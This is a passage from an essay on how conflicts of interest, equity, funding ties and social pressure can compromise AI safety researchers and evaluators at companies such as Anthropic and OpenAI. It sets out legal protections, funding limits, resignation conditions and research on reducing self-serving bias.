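Outside researchers can lack legal protection. Gitau and colleagues give the example of a researcher at an evaluation group who sees that a company has reported only its favourable test results. Because she doesn't work for the company, neither SB 53 nor the federal bill clearly protects her if it retaliates. Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone who receives access to an unreleased model under a written agreement. Anthropic's internal policy seems to let outside research partners report concerns, according to AIWI, but that option depends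 on Anthropic.

Evaluators will see trade secrets, so confidentiality limits what they can tell the public. If the company can remove anything from a report, readers can't tell whether the evaluators found no problems or the company cut them out. An agreement could instead let evaluators publish their overall conclusion without the company's permission, and have them say whether the company withheld anything that would have changed it.

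Fixed terms would also help, because an evaluator whose access lasts for two years whatever she finds is in a much stronger position than one whose access the company can end next week. A law could go further by requiring reviews. Obernolte's draft has a section on audits by independent organisations, but if companies chose and paid their own auditors, they could get the same lenient reports that factories in Gujarat got.

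### Who pays the outsiders?

A growing share of the money for evaluation groups and other safety nonprofits may soon come from people who own stock in AI companies. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund, according to AsiaOne. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to what people intend to give.

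Only some of this money will go to AI safety, since many donors care more about global health or animal welfare. But safety groups are small, and even a tiny fraction of it could exceed their current funding. One existing funder also has had ties to the industry. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving, were early investors in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit so they wouldn't personally profit from it.

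In a 2026 online essay, one critic argued that this money could capture the groups that oversee Anthropic, even if every donor is sincere and nobody makes threats. Donors tend to fund work that makes sense to them, so groups whose tests fit into Anthropic's safety policy would grow, while groups that want the company to stop would not. The critic compared this to a drug company funding the institute that evaluates its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers are honest, the institute becomes less able to say that a drug doesn't work.

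The group's incentives resemble those of an employee with unvested stock. Suppose a group has a budget of $10 million a year, of which $6 million comes from people at Anthropic. If it publishes a report that lowers Anthropic's share price by 5% and their gifts shrink in proportion, it loses $300,000. If the report offends half of those donors and they stop giving, it loses $3 million. The group therefore has much more reason to care what its donors think than to care about the share price.

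Evaluators still have good reasons to take the money. They compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world, and a group that can't afford good researchers will miss things even if it is independent. Anthropic's employees also disagree with one another, and some might be glad to fund the company's critics. Government bodies and older foundations are spending more on AI safety too, so the field may not come to depend on one source. A donor who has sold her shares and left the company has no more financial interest in its success than anyone else.

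A group can publish what it likes for most of a five-year period if it receives the funding all at once instead of having to ask again every spring. It could also limit the share of its funding that comes from people connected to any one company. With a limit of 25%, the group in the example could lose every donor at Anthropic and still have $7.5 million.

The critic predicted that, if the worry is right, within about five years Anthropic wealth should supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest. The critic would consider the worry wrong if more than half the money comes from outside the industry and the groups' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic. The critic admitted having no figures for the current funding shares.

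Anthropic's policy calls for reviewers without major conflicts of interest. A group that gets most of its budget from Anthropic's staff would have trouble meeting that condition, and if enough groups take such money, the company may struggle to find a qualified reviewer who meets it.

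## What can a researcher do before and after taking the job?

A researcher can take some precautions herself, without waiting for others to create laws, reporting channels or outside reviews. Many are easiest before she signs a contract, while she has no shares to lose and no friends at the company.

### Before signing

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave an unusually full public account of such precautions. He had spent almost seven years at a large grantmaker, where his job included working out how dangerous advanced AI might be and publishing his reasoning. He thought he was lucky to have published his core views before joining an AI company, because working there might distort them.

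Publishing their views also exposes researchers to awkward questions from strangers. A reader of the announcement asked Carlsmith why he had not signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. He replied that he was unsure what kind of public support to require, hadn't yet had a chance to think it through, and might still sign.

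Most recruits have no such body of work, but a dated page or two would be enough if it gave a few probabilities and the evidence that would change them. Someone who doesn't want to publish it could give it to a friend.

Carlsmith also agreed with Anthropic on what he could publish. He needs the company's approval to write about his own work there, such as the design of Claude's character. He can write about anything else, including AI risk, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He planned to keep the communications staff informally updated on his upcoming writing about AI.

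He expected this arrangement to have limits. Colleagues could discourage an essay without forbidding it, some of what he learned would be confidential, readers would see him as an Anthropic employee whatever he wrote, and he would be busy. If he couldn't do roughly the public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. The informal updates could add to the social pressure, since a harsh essay is harder to publish after a friendly chat with someone who would prefer a milder one. A recruit who negotiates a similar arrangement should get it in writing, because the manager who agreed to it may leave first.

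She should also have a lawyer read the equity and exit terms. Many of OpenAI's staff seem to have learned their own terms only in 2024. She needs to know whether her employer can cancel vested shares or exclude her from share sales, and whether she will have to sign anything when she leaves. If there is something to sign, she should ask for a copy while the company is still trying to recruit her.

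### A condition for leaving that someone else can check

Carlsmith's condition about public writing would be hard for anyone else to apply, because what he wants to write could change along with his views. Many resolutions have this problem. Suppose a researcher writes on her first day, "I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously." Two years later she could talk herself out of leaving in almost any case, because a company that skips one test is usually still running dozens of others.

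A friend could apply the version on the right.

| | First draft | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The company stops taking safety seriously | The company gives a new model to any outside customer before finishing a test that its safety framework required on 1 January 2027 |
| Evidence | Her impression | The framework as it stood on that date, and the company's published report on the model |
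| Who decides | She does | A named friend who owns no AI stock and works for no AI company |
| First step | Speak up | Object in writing to the head of safety within seven days |
| Last step | Think about leaving | Resign within 90 days of the release unless the company has withdrawn the model or finished the test and published the result |

Suppose the company drops a laboratory trial from its framework in March and releases a model in June without running it. Under the first draft, she might accept that the company had replaced a bad test with a better one. Under the second, her friend compares two public documents and tells her the condition has been met. The condition is still met if the company calls the release a "preview" for 40 selected customers. If a broken server only delays the trial by two days, she objects, the company finishes the trial and publishes the result, and she stays.

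The rewritten condition still has a large gap. A company could run every test and still misread the results, and those results may be confidential, in which case the friend couldn't judge them. She might want a second condition for such cases, judged by a trusted colleague. She should also be free to change her conditions when she learns something, but only at a planned review, and never for a model that is about to launch.

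Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, doubts that anyone can set such lines in advance for a whole company. The podcaster Rob Wiblin asked him at what level of AI capability Anthropic should stop. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of trying to. In less clear cases, he thought the decision should depend on what a pause would achieve, such as whether governments would act or rivals would carry on. This is a good argument against a fixed rule for shutting down a company, but one employee's resignation depends much less on what rivals do, so she can more easily decide in advance what would justify it.

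### After joining

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, warns about "golden handcuffs", meaning that pay at these companies is so high, and often rewards staying so well, that some people don't leave when they think they should. The guide advises employees to keep money and intellectual influences outside the company and to constantly ask themselves whether they could still quit.

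Low spending makes quitting easier. The researcher who put $600,000 in the bank after a tender offer could live on it for five years at $10,000 a month, but only two at $25,000. Carlsmith planned to limit his spending for this reason, but admitted that some risk of distorted incentives would remain.

Friends outside the company also help. 80,000 Hours warns employees not to socialise only with people whose incomes depend on the company's success. Avoiding this may take some effort near San Francisco. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) describes returning to the Bay Area and finding everywhere the mixture of fear and greed that had paralysed him at Anthropic three years earlier. He left after two weeks. This is one man's impression, but it suggests that a friend at a nearby start-up may not have an outsider's perspective. To help, a friend also has to know enough about AI to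 notice a weak argument.

She should set dates to review her written conditions with that friend, perhaps every six months, because someone whose standards are slipping may never feel that she needs a review. One review could fall shortly before a large block of shares vests, when she has most reason to put off a decision. They should also check whether she is still doing the work she was hired to do. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who had applied for work on catastrophic risks.

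| Precaution | What it mainly protects against | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Publish her views first | Cognitive capture | Reveals that her view changed, but not whether for good reasons |
| Agree what she may publish | Contracts that restrict speech | Leaves confidential results and informal pressure |
| Have a lawyer read the terms | Contracts, and threats to vested shares | The company may ask her to sign something new later |
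| Write conditions for leaving | Self-serving bias and cognitive capture | Covers only events she foresaw |
| Keep spending low | Fear of losing her income | She still forfeits unvested shares |
| Keep informed friends outside | Cognitive capture | They can't see confidential evidence |
| Set dates for review | Gradual changes in her standards | Works only if the friend is blunt |

These precautions do little about selection, because each one affects only the person who takes it. The people who take them were probably among the most careful recruits to begin with.

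### A conflict that no precaution removes

Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In 2024 he left Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he had helped build, for a think tank where he would write about AI risk. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he said that he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted to end any confusion about his role in funding decisions, especially given his marriage.

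One reader thought the new job made the conflict worse because Karnofsky would now be trying to influence national policy and, the reader guessed, might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused. Karnofsky answered that his wife had no immediate plan to sell all her equity, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights. He also thought a sale would make little difference, because he couldn't claim to be impartial while married to the company's president.

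He was right that a sale would not make him impartial, but it could have reduced the conflict. If Amodei gives away 80% of her founder's stake of about $20 billion, as she has pledged, the couple will keep about $4 billion, and a 5% fall in the share price would cost them $200 million.

Karnofsky has relied mainly on disclosure. He has said publicly that his wife owns equity in Anthropic and OpenAI, but not how much, and he used to open meetings by mentioning the marriage if he wasn't sure people knew. He also told people that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that almost everything he argued for would, if anything, lower the value of her shares.

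Listeners can still misjudge how much to discount Karnofsky's advice, as the estimators did in the coin-jar experiments. Some also overcorrected, and he complained that people had wrongly inferred his opinions on particular questions from his marriage. Giving up authority over grants was a stronger safeguard, because it works even when listeners misjudge him. When he later joined Anthropic, he had a conflict of interest as an employee as well as through his marriage.

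### Do these habits work?

Experiments on lawsuits give some reason for hope. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 49 pairs of business students negotiate the dispute over the motorcycle collision. In 23 of the pairs, both students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Only one of those pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26.

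The students also predicted what a judge would award. Without the list, those playing the injured motorcyclist predicted $21,783 more on average than those playing the driver. With the list, the gap was $4,676, small enough to be due to chance.

Simply telling people about the bias had no effect. In earlier experiments, Babcock and colleagues found that people who had learned about it expected to see it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune. Reading a great deal about conflicts of interest may therefore do nothing to protect a safety researcher's judgment.

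Stark and Milyavsky tried a similar exercise on 468 law students acting as lawyers for one side. Listing weaknesses again made their predictions of the judge's award less biased, but it didn't remove the bias in what they considered a fair settlement. A researcher advising on a release has to predict whether the model will help someone make a weapon, and also judge whether the risk is acceptable, which is closer to a question of fairness. The exercise may help more with the prediction.

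It may also work less well when the stakes are real. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of lawyers with actual cases in which listing weaknesses did not reduce overconfidence. The researchers who ran it suggested that people resist such exercises more when they care more about the outcome. If so, the exercise would be less useful to someone with $10 million of stock.

Deciding on criteria in advance can also reduce bias. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, asked people to judge applicants for jobs such as police chief. People tended to decide that the job required whatever qualifications the male applicant had. This bias disappeared when they had to commit to their criteria before learning the applicant's sex. Similarly, a researcher who decides which tests matter before she sees the results has less room to favour the tests the model passed.

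A researcher still has to do what she promised. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11% accepted. The offer raised the share of all smokers who passed by about three percentage points, so it probably had a large effect on those who accepted. Binding commitments may likewise help the few safety staff who are willing to make them. But unlike the smokers, who lost money if they broke their promise, a researcher who promises to resign loses money by keeping hers.

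### Should she take the job at all?

80,000 Hours, which last substantially updated its guide in August 2024, gives its recommendation as "it's complicated". It thinks some jobs that directly reduce catastrophic risks are among the most useful anywhere. It advises against most other jobs at AI companies, including sales and communications, unless the applicant strongly trusts the company's leaders. It also says a suitable recruit understands AI risk very well, is less sensitive than average to money and social pressure, and is ready to leave.

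80,000 Hours' more recent page, *What should you do next?*, tells people already inside AI companies that they have rare influence which "may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, staff put pressure on the company over its political activities. The other two are about work that Daniel Kokotajlo and Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, did after leaving. These two examples are better evidence for taking such a job for a while than for staying in it.

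Joe Rogero, an AI safety advocate, always tells software engineers who ask him about these jobs not to take them, partly because he thinks the pressure to build more powerful models distorts what employees think and say, and that those who hope to resist it will probably fail. He also doubts that they could raise the alarm in time. Companies reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, and an employee who blows the whistle will probably lose access to it, so she may wait too long for perfect evidence. If she has written down in advance what evidence would be enough, she is less likely to wait too long, but a junior employee still won't have access to the most sensitive information.

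His main objection is that most safety work at these companies makes their products more useful or gives them an excuse to keep building stronger models, without solving the hardest problems. That objection would apply even to someone with perfect judgment.

Suppose a researcher's tests lower the chance of a catastrophe by three in a million, but her work also raises it by two in a million by helping the company grow faster, so on balance she does good. If she gradually becomes more lenient and her tests achieve half as much, the benefit falls to 1.5 in a million while the harm stays at two, and she does more harm than good. Precautions matter most in a job like this, where leniency can turn a net benefit into a net harm. They can't justify a job that would do more harm than good even if she never became more lenient, which is how Rogero sees most of this work.

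Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks a safety researcher can do good at a company that is harmful overall. Nobody can measure the two effects well enough to settle the disagreement.

Rogero also argued that no individual newcomer could slow a company down from inside. The events of 2026 are consistent with that, because OpenAI's researchers changed some of its policies by acting together. But they could do so only because many people who worried about AI had taken jobs there.

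Rogero recommends policy work or independent groups such as METR instead, and thinks anyone a leading AI company would hire is already good enough to do valuable research elsewhere. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes moving from Anthropic to METR. He left because he thinks competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. METR gains someone who knows from the inside how a safety team works, but Anthropic had his help during the years he spent learning that.
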